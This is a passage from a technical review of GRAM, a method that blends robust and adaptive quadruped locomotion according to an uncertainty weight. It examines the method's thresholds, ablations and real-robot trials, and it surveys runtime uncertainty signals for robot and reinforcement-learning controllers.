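The weight halves with every increase of 0.03 in *s*, so it has fallen by 90% halfway between the two percentiles. In the earlier example, these thresholds would give α = 1 for the samples that nearly agree, and the policy would receive their mean, (1.0, −0.5). For the samples with *s* = 0.25, α would be 0.03, and the policy would receive about (0.03, −0.02), which is almost the robust latent feature.

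The rule produces false alarms at a known rate. By construction, 10% of in-distribution steps have a signal above δ, and 1% have one at or above the 99th percentile. In a familiar 20-second episode of 1,000 steps, α is therefore below 1 on about 100 steps and 0.01 or less on about 10 of them. Better training of the epinet would not reduce these numbers, because the percentiles would shift with the signal.

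The counts are averages over many episodes. Successive histories share nearly all their steps, so high values of *s* probably come in runs. One episode might contain a two-second stretch of partly robust walking, and another none. Such stretches are probably most common in contexts near the edge of the training range, such as very slippery ground, because the student has seen fewer similar histories.

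In familiar conditions, the rule gives an average weight α of about 0.92 if the values of *s* between the two percentiles are evenly spread. An average of 0.9 on a new surface would therefore not suggest that the surface is unfamiliar.

How GRAM reacts to an unfamiliar context depends on the rarest histories in training. For example, if the 90th percentile is 0.10 and the 99th is 0.30, a new surface with *s* = 0.30 gives α = 0.01. If a few odd training histories raise the 99th percentile to 1.00, β drops to about 5 and the same surface gives α = 0.36. If the training values are tightly bunched, with a 99th percentile of 0.11, α is practically zero for that surface, and even *s* = 0.12 would make the behaviour almost completely robust. The thresholds adjust automatically to the training set, but a few odd histories can make GRAM shift more slowly towards robust behaviour as *s* rises.

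Using only eight samples adds noise to the weight. If the samples follow a normal distribution, the typical error in *s* is about 19% when the disagreement is spread evenly over the eight numbers of the latent feature, and about 53% when it is all in one number. In the worked example, a true value of 0.12 should give α = 0.63, but a 19% overestimate gives 0.37 and a 19% underestimate gives 1. The formula does no smoothing over time, so if the robot draws new random inputs at every step, the weight can jump while the robot's surroundings stay the same. The false-alarm counts already allow for this noise, as long as the values used to set the thresholds also came from eight samples.

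The exact percentiles may matter little in practice. In the first version of the paper, Queeney and colleagues tried every pair from the 75th, 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles, and average performance in simulation stayed much the same. The pairs do differ considerably in how often they lower α. With the 75th and 90th percentiles, α is below 1 on about 250 steps of a familiar episode and at most 0.01 on about 100. With the 95th and 99th, the counts are about 50 and 10. Perhaps most of the unfamiliar contexts in the test produced signals far above all of these thresholds, while some extra robust walking did little harm in the familiar ones. If so, the choice would matter more on a task where robust behaviour hurts performance more, or where the dangerous contexts differ only slightly from the training data.

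## How much of the benefit comes from the weight itself?

In the least familiar conditions tested in simulation, GRAM scored 0.16 higher than an ordinary adaptive policy on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight α accounts for about 0.03 of that lead. Most of the rest comes from training adaptive and robust behaviour together in one network.

### Scores in familiar and unfamiliar conditions

In each 20-second episode, the simulated Go2 received a random velocity command of up to 1 m/s forwards or backwards and up to 1 m/s to either side. Queeney and colleagues scored it from 0 to 1 on how closely it followed the command. A robot that stood still would score above zero because some of the commands are slow. Under the published reward formula, it would collect about 19% of the reward for linear velocity.

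All the policies trained on flat, solid ground with the same ranges of friction, added mass, motor strength and sensor bias. The in-distribution tests drew contexts from these ranges. The four near out-of-distribution tests used 6 kg of added mass, a 5° slope, 5 cm rough terrain, or a locked back hip joint. The four far tests used 9 kg of added mass, a 10° slope, 10 cm rough terrain, or a randomly chosen locked joint.

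| Policy | In-distribution | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 0.79 ± 0.02 | 0.58 ± 0.01 |
| Robust | 0.87 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 0.59 ± 0.01 |
| Adaptive (teacher-student) | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.42 ± 0.03 |
| Domain-randomised | 0.93 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.43 ± 0.03 |

GRAM scores within 0.02 of the adaptive policy in familiar conditions, highest of all the policies in near ones, and within 0.01 of the robust policy in far ones. The domain-randomised policy, which does not estimate the context, stays within 0.01 of the adaptive policy throughout. On this task, adapting to the context therefore improved the score very little, even where the estimate was good.

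### Removing one part at a time

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a design to measure what that part contributes. Queeney and colleagues report three.

| Variant | In-distribution | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GRAM | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 0.79 ± 0.02 | 0.58 ± 0.01 |
| No weighting module | 0.93 ± 0.00 | 0.80 ± 0.01 | 0.55 ± 0.02 |
| Separate data collection | 0.92 ± 0.00 | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 0.46 ± 0.03 |
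| Two policies and a switch | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 0.41 ± 0.02 |

The variant with no weighting module goes through the same joint training but always acts on its estimate of the context, which amounts to fixing α at 1. It still scores 0.55 in far conditions, 0.13 above the ordinary adaptive policy. Adding the weight raises that score to 0.58 and lowers the other two scores by 0.01 each.

Differences this small are close to the noise. In the charts of the paper's first version, the error bars are standard deviations across five training runs. If the ± figures in the table are too, a t-test on the 0.03 gain gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the gain is probably real. If they are standard errors, the p-value is about 0.2 and the gain could easily be chance. Because the scores are rounded, the unrounded gain could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.04. The 0.01 loss in near conditions is within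 the noise on either reading. Each far score averages four different changes, so the weight may help a lot with one and not at all with another.

Taken at face value, the scores imply that the weight raises the average return only if the robot spends more than a quarter of its time in far conditions. A designer might still want it for a robot that meets such conditions less often, because a fall can do far more harm than the lost velocity reward reflects. But the published averages do not separate falls from slow walking.

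Joint training helps a lot even when the robot never uses its robust behaviour. Queeney and colleagues suggest that robust training also regularises the rest of the policy, meaning that it discourages responses that work only in narrow conditions. This may depend on each simulated robot alternating between the two kinds of training within an episode. The variant with separate data collection keeps the weight and both kinds of training, but each robot stays in one kind for a whole episode. Its far score is 0.46, only 0.04 above the ordinary adaptive policy.

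The variant with α fixed at 1 never moves between the two behaviours and still scores 0.55, so practice at moving between them can't be the whole explanation. A more likely reason is that under alternation, a robot often begins a stretch of adaptive walking just after the adversary has pushed it, so the adaptive behaviour learns to recover from a stumble. With separate data, its training never includes the aftermath of a push. If this is right, joint training works mainly by making the adaptive behaviour more robust, and less of the benefit comes from the weight. Training with separate data and no weight would help to test this, but none of the three ablations combines the two.

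Simpler ways of making the adaptive policy more robust were less effective. In the first version of the paper, Queeney and colleagues added random noise to the latent feature during training. This improved the adaptive policy in unfamiliar conditions, but it still performed well below GRAM. Training the student network on 10 or 50 times as much stored data brought no improvement.

The most surprising result came from the variant with two policies, which switched to a separate robust policy when uncertainty crossed a threshold. The robust policy in the first table scores 0.59 in far conditions, but the combination scores only 0.41 and matches the ordinary adaptive policy to within 0.01 in all three groups. The switch may have triggered rarely, or too late to prevent a fall. It may also have triggered often but left the robust policy in postures it had never learned to recover from. The averages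 fit either explanation, so this result is weak evidence against switching in general, though it does show that a good fallback and an uncertainty signal are not enough.

*Generalized Locomotion in Out-of-distribution Conditions with Robust Transformer* (2025) points to a related weakness in ROAM, an earlier method that draws on several behaviour modules. ROAM coped less well when a different leg or joint failed, which the paper attributes mainly to training each module only in its own scenario.

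The share due to the weight can be larger on other tasks. *PROOF* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) trained a camera-guided Go2 to walk blind when its images are corrupted. In simulation, the robot never succeeded without this training. With it, success rates were 73–96% depending on the terrain, and adding an uncertainty estimate and a gate that shuts out bad images raised them to 95–100%. Here too the fallback training contributed most, but the gate's contribution was clearly larger than noise.

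### How α behaved

Queeney and colleagues report both the average of α and the average of its lowest quarter. In unfamiliar conditions, the overall average was moderate but the average of the lowest quarter was low. The uncertainty signal therefore rose sharply at certain moments, and for much of the remaining time GRAM kept using its estimate of the context, rather than having the robot walk cautiously from the moment it recognised a strange situation.

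This pattern fits the small effect in the ablation. If the adaptive behaviour is already fairly robust, the weight can matter only during the brief drops. Averages over whole episodes cannot show whether those drops came when the robot was about to fall.

The clearest evidence that the signal measures unfamiliarity comes from training with heavier loads. With the default training range of up to 3 kg, GRAM lowered α for large added masses and performed much like the robust policy at 9 kg. After training with up to 9 kg, it kept α high across the range and performed much like the adaptive policy. Because α differed under the same load, it did not depend on the load alone.

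### Trials on the real robot

The hardware experiments tested three policies in seven conditions, with five attempts per combination, for a total of 105 controlled trials. In each trial, the robot had to walk six metres at a commanded speed of 1 m/s. The table gives the time to the goal for the four moderate conditions, in which every attempt succeeded, and the number of successes for the three hard ones.

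| Condition | GRAM | Robust | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 7.95 ± 0.05 s | 8.07 ± 0.18 s | 8.62 ± 0.04 s |
| Frozen back hip | 7.70 ± 0.16 s | 8.79 ± 0.20 s | 9.33 ± 0.30 s |
| 5° downhill | 6.97 ± 0.17 s | 7.05 ± 0.16 s | 7.05 ± 0.15 s |
| 5° uphill | 10.03 ± 0.23 s | 10.92 ± 0.50 s | 12.51 ± 0.35 s |
| 9 kg payload | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Slippery surface | 5/5 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Ramp to foam | 5/5 | 4/5 | 0/5 |

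Across the moderate conditions, GRAM averaged 8.17 seconds, the robust policy 8.71 and the adaptive policy 9.38. GRAM's lead over the robust policy came almost entirely from the frozen hip and the uphill slope, and the two were about equal on flat ground and downhill. GRAM was slightly faster with a frozen hip than with all its joints working, which suggests that differences of a quarter of a second may not be meaningful.

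The adaptive policy did best in familiar simulated conditions, but on the real robot it was slower than the robust policy even on flat ground with no added load. Queeney and colleagues attribute this to the gap between simulation and reality, which the adaptive policy was not robust enough to handle. The real robot may never have been fully in-distribution for a policy trained on such moderate variations. The robust policy's caution put it 0.07 behind the adaptive policy in simulation but was no disadvantage on the real robot.

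In the hard conditions, GRAM succeeded in 15 of 15 attempts, the robust policy in 12 and the adaptive policy in 2. Many of the adaptive policy's failures came when the surface changed partway through, as when the robot first stepped onto the foam or the slippery whiteboard. The adaptive policy's deficit is far too large to be chance, but the gap between GRAM and the robust policy could be. Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.22 for 15 against 12, meaning that two equally reliable policies would differ by at least this much about 22% of the time. Five attempts also give little information about any single condition, since a policy that succeeds only 55% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all five.

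The hardware trials didn't test the variant without the weighting module. In simulation, that variant came within 0.03 of full GRAM in far conditions, so it might have completed the same tasks on the real robot. The hardware results are therefore good evidence that GRAM as a whole outperforms an ordinary adaptive policy, but they provide no evidence about how much the weight contributes.

### Could broader training or longer memory replace the weight?

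If most of the benefit comes from making the adaptive behaviour itself more robust, an engineer might drop the weight altogether. LocoFormer, the broadly trained policy with a long memory, is the most ambitious attempt at this. It has no uncertainty signal and no separate robust behaviour.

Liu and colleagues tested LocoFormer beyond its training range by doubling the randomisation of the robots' physical properties on rough terrain. They measured how long the robots stayed upright in six-second runs after different amounts of time to adapt. LocoFormer coped well even with no time to adapt, and all four body types improved substantially after a short period of adaptation. Adaptation can therefore keep working outside the training range, and an uncertainty signal that reduced it there might do harm.

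LocoFormer is weakest in the first few seconds. When the researchers locked one knee of a walking Go2, it tipped forwards before learning to shift its weight back, and it walked on three legs after two or three seconds. A two-legged robot with no ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked stably on its third. Weighting between robust and adaptive behaviour could still help during this early period. LocoFormer also required about 500 times as much computation as a policy for one robot, although Liu and colleagues spread that computation over 100,000 generated robots.

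It is less clear how much of LocoFormer's success depends on its long memory. The comparison included a similar network with a memory of only 64 steps, which also received a description of the robot's body. On three quadrupeds, this short-memory network covered an average of 94% of the distance to the goal, compared with 96% for LocoFormer. The large gaps were on more unusual robots, such as a two-legged robot without ankles, where the short-memory network scored 7% and LocoFormer scored 87%. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion (2026)* likewise found that a memory of 20 steps was enough to identify changed body parameters within 0.4 seconds. A memory about as short as GRAM's 16 steps may be enough for adaptation on a single quadruped.

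*Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2026) tests the same rival view on racing cars. Its method, SPARC, trains a teacher and a student at the same time instead of one after the other, again with no explicit weight. Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues ranked about 500 cars in the simulator Gran Turismo 7 by how unusual their properties were, trained on the more typical 80% and tested on the rest. On three tracks, SPARC completed a lap with 98%, 89% and 100% of the unseen cars, compared with 95%, 82% and 100% for a policy with neither memory nor context.

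Another experiment varied one car's engine power and mass between 75% and 125% of their normal values in training, and between 50% and 150% in testing. SPARC completed laps in 99.9% of the test settings outside the training range, compared with 99.2% for a version of RMA, the two-stage adaptive method. With so few failures, a weight could hardly have improved the completion rate.

Their results also support using the weight. One policy received the true properties of each car, even during testing, so it had no estimation error. It completed laps with only 91%, 90% and 85% of the unseen cars on the three tracks. On two of those tracks, ignoring the car's properties would have worked better than knowing them exactly. A policy can therefore respond badly to an unfamiliar context even when it identifies that context perfectly. Pulling the latent feature towards a neutral value, as GRAM does,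 guards against this error as well as against bad estimates. The comparison is imperfect because the policy given the true properties had no memory of recent movement, and such memory may help in other ways.

The benefit of adaptation beyond the training range also varied by task. Grooten and colleagues trained simulated walkers in wind and tested them over a range of wind speeds twice as wide. On a two-legged running task called HalfCheetah, SPARC averaged a return of 10,018, compared with 5,725 for the policy without memory. On a walking task, the figures were 2,528 and 2,496, a difference much smaller than the error bars. All of these tests ran in simulation.

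Broader training helps most with the kinds of change it includes. In the first version of the GRAM paper, Queeney and colleagues added frozen joints to the training conditions, but not rough terrain. Domain randomisation still generalised poorly to rough terrain, while GRAM did better. This result does not refute the case for breadth, because LocoFormer's training was far broader, but it does suggest that modestly extending the training ranges does not make a policy robust to unanticipated changes. *Beyond Domain Randomization (2026)* instead adapts an already trained policy to one specific target environment, which assumes that the engineer knows where the robot will work.

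A fair test would add a weight to a broadly trained policy and change nothing else. *CARO (2026)* shows part of the method by comparing ways of adapting in policies that all trained on the same flat ground, with the same reward and randomisation ranges. Direct comparisons with GRAM are harder to find. Neither SPARC's experiments nor the simulated tests in *PROOF* include it as a baseline, so the estimate of 0.03 for the weight comes from one group's ablation on one robot.

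## What can be measured as uncertainty while a controller is running?

Suppose a robot arm has learned to lift empty jugs using a camera, and is then given an opaque jug full of water. The camera image looks like the training images, so a measure of how unusual the image is stays low. A model that predicts the arm's next movement is accurate until the arm starts to lift, and then its error jumps. The likelihood of failure depends on how close the motors are to their limits. If the jug is empty but stands on an unfamiliar tablecloth, the image measure rises, but the prediction error stays low and the arm may lift the jug as well as before.

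Uncertainty signals give different readings because some compare the policy's inputs with its training data, some check the effects of its actions, and some estimate how well the task will go. GRAM uses one possible signal, the epinet's disagreement about the latent feature. The table shows the expected response of each kind of signal.

| Signal | Extra work per decision | Full jug | New tablecloth |
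|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among policies | One pass through each policy | Rises only if the arm's movement becomes unfamiliar | May rise |
| Variance predicted by the policy | Almost none | Low, because the image is familiar | Unpredictable |
| Distance of the image from training data | One comparison | Low | Rises |
| Error of a one-step prediction | One or more predictions | Rises once lifting starts | Low, if the model does not use the image |
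| Spread of a generative policy's actions | Up to twenty sampled plans | Low before lifting | May rise |

### Disagreement among several models

The networks in an ensemble start training from different random weights. Their disagreement is the average squared distance of the *M* predictions from their mean:

$$U = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert \hat y_m - \bar y\rVert^2.$$

A controller can measure uncertainty by how much the predictions of *M* separate networks disagree. The prediction can be an action, the next state, or a value (the expected return from the current state onwards). As with GRAM's epinet, disagreement mainly reflects epistemic uncertainty (a lack of data). Training and running *M* networks takes about *M* times as much computation as one.

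What the neural networks predict matters a great deal. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) studied Pensieve, a learned policy that picks the picture quality for each four-second piece of a streamed video. The fallback controller, which takes over when uncertainty is high, was a simple rule called Buffer-Based. Pensieve beat this rule on network conditions like those in its training data, but on unfamiliar conditions it usually did worse than the rule and sometimes worse than random choice.

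Rotman and colleagues compared three signals for switching from Pensieve to the rule: the novelty of recent network speeds, disagreement among five policies, and disagreement among five value networks. They set the thresholds so that all three versions performed equally well in-distribution, then tested them on 30 mismatched pairs of training and test data. Each version had a better average, median and worst result than Pensieve alone. But disagreement among policies was clearly the weakest signal, and its average result was still worse than random choice.

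They explain that separately trained policies can learn different but equally good behaviour, so they disagree even on familiar data, which forces the threshold up. The value networks did not have this problem because they all evaluated the same policy. Novelty detection gave the best average and worst-case performance, while the value networks gave the best single results. One likely reason for those single results is that value networks can agree on an unfamiliar input, which leaves Pensieve in control where it still works.

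The computing time for the three signals differed mostly in training. Each policy took about eight hours to train and each value network about four, while the novelty detector took under eight seconds. At run time, the policy signal took 3 milliseconds per decision, the value signal 4 and the novelty signal 0.5. These times are negligible for a controller that makes a decision every few seconds, but 4 milliseconds would be a fifth of the time available to a robot that acts fifty times a second.

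Monte Carlo dropout runs one trained network many times, each time with a random selection of its units switched off, and uses the variance of the outputs as the measure of uncertainty. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with ensembles of ten value estimates that shared their early layers. They trained agents to find a goal in a small grid world, then moved the start and goal positions progressively further from the training ranges. They scored detection by F1, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of unfamiliar states that raised an alarm. The ensembles scored between 0.67 and 0.96, and did better as the change grew. Dropout scored between 0.02 and 0.74, and its scores had no visible relation to the size of the change. At one point dropout's uncertainty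 fell sharply while the agent's return was also falling.

In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) altered a simulator's physics or corrupted its images, and likewise found that ensembles were the best of three uncertainty methods.

A Laplace approximation produces something like an ensemble from one trained network. It treats the weights as uncertain, with a Gaussian distribution around their trained values θ̂:

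$$\theta \sim \mathcal N\!\left(\hat\theta,\; H^{-1}\right), \qquad H = \nabla^2_\theta \mathcal L(\hat\theta).$$

*H* is the curvature of the training loss. If the loss barely changes when a weight changes, the data barely constrain that weight, and its value varies widely across the sampled networks. Engineers usually apply the method only to the last layer, because *H* for the whole network would be enormous. Bui, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) sampled policies this way in *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, and choosing an action took only about 3% longer.

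### Uncertainty about where the feet will land

For a walking robot, disagreement can depend on the robot's next movement as well as on the ground. Singh, Aluckal and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion*, trained a network to predict where a quadruped's four feet will land, given the heights of the ground ahead and the commanded velocity. They ran three ensemble members with twenty dropout samples each, for 60 passes per prediction, and used the variance of the predicted footholds as the signal. The same patch of ground can therefore give a low signal at a slow walk and a high one at a speed not included in training. They also added a term to the training loss to make the variance rise with the prediction error.

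The training data came only from flat ground at constant velocity. In simulation on wavy, stepped and spiked terrain, the stretches with the highest uncertainty had larger foothold errors than the rest in all nine runs. On the real robot, those stretches had larger errors in only three of nine runs, equal errors to the nearest centimetre in two, and smaller errors in four. Terrain roughness was an even worse signal, since the stretches it flagged had larger errors in only one of the nine runs.

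Singh and colleagues then had a path planner avoid areas of high uncertainty. Over ten simulated runs, the mismatch between the robot's predicted and actual stability was 37% lower on average than with a planner that avoided only obstacles. A single run accounts for more than half of this gain, and without it the reduction is 22%. The uncertainty estimate helped the planner in simulation, but the real-robot results are too weak to rely on it for setting a weight α.

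### Variance that the network predicts itself

A network can also output a variance σ² next to its prediction μ. The usual training loss for a target *y* is

$$\mathcal L = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln \sigma^2.$$

The first term penalises a small variance when the error is large, and the second penalises a large variance regardless of the error. For a group of similar inputs, the best σ² is their average squared error. If the squared errors on similar training images average 0.04, the network learns to output a variance of 0.04 for such images.

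Predicting variance requires only a few extra outputs, which an engineer can add after training. *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a trained generative model to predict its variance preserved the quality of its output.

Predicted variance measures aleatoric uncertainty. It is high when outcomes vary in familiar situations, but training does not constrain it in situations the data did not cover. *LM-X* (2026), which trains a robot policy with this loss, states that the result does not isolate epistemic uncertainty or certify safety out of distribution. When the jug is full, the network outputs the variance it learned for images of empty jugs.

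Evidential methods try to fill this gap by having the network also output *n*, the number of virtual observations behind its prediction. The uncertainty about the mean is then σ²/*n*, as for an average of *n* measurements. With σ² = 0.04, it is 0.0004 for *n* = 100 and 0.04 for *n* = 1. But training targets give the network little information about the right *n* for an unfamiliar input. Natural posterior networks therefore tie *n* to the estimated density of training data near the input, so the signal partly measures distance from the training data.

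### Distance from the training data

The Mahalanobis distance compares an input *x* with the mean *m* of the training inputs, after scaling by their covariance matrix Σ:

$$U = (x-m)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-m).$$

If one joint angle usually varies by 0.1 radians and another by 1, and they vary independently, a deviation of 0.5 from the mean adds 25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance for the first joint and 0.25 for the second. The calculation takes little compute, but it treats the training data as one oval cloud, so an input in an empty gap between two clusters can have a distance near zero.

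Density estimates can follow training data with a more complicated shape. A kernel density estimate places a small bump on each training input, adds the bumps into a density, and uses the negative logarithm of that density as the uncertainty signal. Nearest-neighbour methods measure the distance to the closest training inputs. Both need stored training data, and density estimates become less accurate as the number of input dimensions grows. Random network distillation needs no stored data. Like GRAM's epinet, it trains one network to copy a fixed random one, but it uses the copying error directly as the signal.

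In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) applied a distance measure to a policy that takes camera images, a written instruction and the robot's own position as inputs. They left the policy unchanged and compared its internal representation *z* of the current input with those of the training examples *Z*:

$$U = 1 - k(z,Z)\,(K+\lambda I)^{-1}k(Z,z), \qquad k(z,z') = e^{-\lVert z-z'\rVert^2/2\ell^2}.$$

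*K* contains the similarity *k* between every pair of training examples, ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, and λ is a small constant. With a single training example and λ close to zero, *U* is 0 at that example, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. With more examples, *U* is low near any of them.

Keller and colleagues compared this distance measure with disagreement between two separately trained policies. Scoring 500 starting situations on a graphics processor took 0.8 minutes with the fastest version of the distance measure and 38.8 minutes with the two policies. The distance measure also required only one pass over the training examples and one matrix calculation, without a second policy.

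They then altered the starting observations in simulated household tasks. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that an altered observation scores higher than an unaltered one (0.5 is chance). The first column of scores uses a representation late in the policy, where all the inputs have mixed. The last column uses the best of four measures, each of which covers one input before mixing.

| Change | Distance, whole policy | Two policies | Distance, best single input |
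|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction reworded | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Main camera moved | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Target object moved 10 cm | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Mild noise on both images | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Reported hand position wrong by 3 cm | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Instruction names objects that are absent | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

A single uncertainty score for the whole input can hide a change in one part of it. For example, an error in the reported hand position barely affects a score for the whole policy, although a measure on the position alone detects it perfectly. But when the instruction names objects that aren't in the scene, the instruction and the scene are each familiar, so only a measure taken after the policy combines them can detect the conflict.

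An unfamiliar input does not always reduce success. Across the different changes, detection scores and loss of success had a rank correlation of 0.75–0.79, but mild image noise raised the score for the wrist camera with no observed loss of success. The fallback is not always better on an unfamiliar input either. Keller and colleagues used a second policy, trained with altered inputs, as a stronger supervisor. When the wrist camera went black, the supervisor succeeded in 50% of attempts and the original policy in none. When something hid most of the target object, the supervisor did 9 percentage points worse than the original.

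An uncertainty measure can also score well because the test is easy. With unaltered observations, the distance measure ranked tasks by failure rate about as well as policy disagreement did, with a rank correlation of 0.77 against 0.75 for disagreement. Counting the training demonstrations for each task gave 0.82. A measure could score well on this test mostly by recognising tasks with little data, which is much easier than predicting which attempts at a familiar task will fail.

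*Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to ignore harmless novelty, such as a black ceiling seen by a ground robot that trained in buildings with white ones. A generative model turns the strange image into several similar images that look like the training data, and a second network predicts from each whether the robot will collide. If all the versions show a white ceiling over the same corridor, the predictions agree and the uncertainty is low. An unfamiliar obstacle may become a wall in one version and open floor in another, so the predictions differ. In the paper's tests, combining this approach with each of four standard uncertainty methods improved the trade-off between time under the robot's own control and crashes avoided.

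### Surprise after acting

None of these distance measures reacts to the full jug if they cover only the image. For changed dynamics, the direct test is to predict the next state from the current state and action, then compare the prediction with the outcome:

$$U_t = \min_{i}\,\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat s^{(i)}_{t+1}\rVert^2.$$

Here the predictions ŝ are samples from an ensemble of models that each output a range of possible next states. Because the signal uses the smallest error, it stays low when the outcome was likely under any of the models, so ordinary randomness seldom raises it. The method requires a dynamics model and a set of predictions at every step. Its weakness is that the signal can rise only after the robot has acted and sensed the result.

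*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) introduced some of the earliest benchmarks for this problem and used a recurrent network's prediction errors as the main detector. More recently, in *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights of a simulated lunar lander. They then ran 20 episodes for each of nine kinds of fault, introducing the fault a third of the way through the episode. Because some signals drift during a flight, they compared each score with the score at the same moment of an undisturbed episode. Under this comparison, the AUROC of one detector that had looked good under a simpler comparison fell to 0.54.

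Prediction error had the highest average AUROC, at 0.87. Statistics over a window of recent steps reached 0.84, kernel density 0.73, ensemble disagreement 0.72 and Mahalanobis distance 0.65. The table gives the best detector for seven of the faults.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Window statistics | 0.999 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Kernel density | 0.997 |
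| All movements scaled up | Prediction error | 0.927 |
| Engine command stuck | Kernel density | 0.919 |
| Movements gradually scaled up | Prediction error | 0.869 |
| Readings arrive late | Prediction error | 0.697 |
| Movements scaled up only when the main engine fires | Prediction error | 0.636 |

Scaling the movements imitates a change in mass or friction, so it is the closest match to the full jug. Disagreement can miss such a change, because ensemble members trained on many similar states and actions will predict the same outcome even when they are all wrong. The prediction error then rises but the disagreement does not. The score in the last row is low partly because the test counted every step after the fault began as abnormal, when only some were.

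The study covers one policy on one simple task, but other evidence also supports simple statistics. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used only an episode's average and its similarity to a summary of the training data. Its detector was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than strong alternatives and used about 600 times less computation. But averaging over an episode takes time, so this accuracy may not carry over to decisions made within a fraction of a second.

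Prediction error and model disagreement can complement each other. Bui and colleagues added the two together in an agent that kept learning after deployment and responded to uncertainty by trying more varied actions, which is the opposite of caution. In a hopping task with changed friction, the full method scored 48.0, compared with 35.1 without the prediction error and 30.8 without the Laplace samples. On the standard version of the task, the scores were 88.2, 87.3 and 83.4, so the prediction error made a clear difference only when the dynamics had changed.

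### Signals inside generative policies

Many recent robot policies generate a short plan of future actions by flow matching. They start from random noise and move it step by step towards a plan, following a learned velocity field *v*. Different starting noise can lead to different plans, so the simplest signal is the spread among several samples. *Look Where It Matters* (2026) computes it as

$$U = \frac{1}{hD}\sum_{j=1}^{h}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\operatorname{std}_k\!\left(A^{(k)}_{j,d}\right),$$

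where *A* is the planned movement in direction *d* at step *j* of sample *k*, and std is the standard deviation over the samples. The sum covers only the *h* steps that the robot is about to execute. A related signal, action entropy, summarises the spread through the covariance of the samples.

Spread is slow to measure because it requires generating many plans, and it can be large because several plans are good rather than because the policy is uncertain. If two pots stand on a table and the robot may pick up either first, half the sampled plans may go left and half right, even though all of them are good. Separately trained policies can also disagree because there are several good plans.

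Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty*, instead measured uncertainty around the one plan that the robot will follow. At a point τ of the way from noise (τ = 0) to finished plan (τ = 1), the signal is

$$U = \frac{(1-\tau)^2}{\tau}\left[d + (1-\tau)\,\operatorname{div} v\right].$$

Here *d* is the number of values in the plan, and the divergence, div *v*, measures whether nearby paths spread apart or come together. If all nearby paths lead to the same plan, the divergence is −*d*/(1 − τ), and *U* is zero. The less the paths converge, the larger *U* becomes.

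In the tests, generating a plan took 68 milliseconds without an uncertainty estimate, 204 with divergence and 583 with entropy from twenty samples. Entropy rose much more than divergence when the robot had to put two pots on a stove. A robot that replanned sooner under high uncertainty succeeded in 75% of attempts with either signal, but made about 15% fewer decisions with divergence.

Ben-Ami and colleagues also displaced the objects in ten simulated tasks. The average divergence signal rose with every increase in displacement. Success fell from 99.6% with the objects in their usual places to 89.8% at the smallest displacement, then to 54.7%, 34.0% and 10.2% at larger ones. These averages do not show how well the signal distinguishes individual failed attempts from successful ones. Replanning more often in response to the signal raised the last three success rates only slightly, to 57.8%,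 37.1% and 11.7%. A signal can track failure closely and still bring little benefit if the controller has no better way to respond.

The curvature of the path from noise to plan is a signal that takes even less computation, because it needs no extra passes through the network. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) found that the velocity field is nearly regular when the next action is clear. Both ambiguous and unfamiliar situations distort the field, so curvature alone may not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

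Comparing two policies indicates missing training data better than measuring the spread of one policy's plans. The method in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) follows one policy's path and measures how far the other policy's velocities differ at the same points, so the result does not depend on both policies happening to choose the same plan. Keller and colleagues used this as the two-policy signal in their comparison. They found that the spread of a single policy's plans indicated missing data only when the gaps were large. The correlation between spread and lack of data was 0.64 when seven of ten tasks had no demonstrations. Once every task had some, it dropped to 0.21, compared with 0.82 for the two-policy signal.

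A detector can also learn to predict failure. *SAFE* (2025) trains on a policy's internal features during successful and failed attempts, and outputs the likelihood of failure. It outperformed a range of other detectors on tasks absent from its training. This approach requires examples of failure, which are expensive to collect on real robots. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) trained only on successes, using scores that include random network distillation, an evidential network and a density estimate. The best balanced accuracy, averaged over these scores, was about 76% in simulation. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of failures and successes classified correctly, so guessing would give 50%. A robot that relied on such a detector would still often misjudge when to be cautious.

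### Smoothing and the delay it adds

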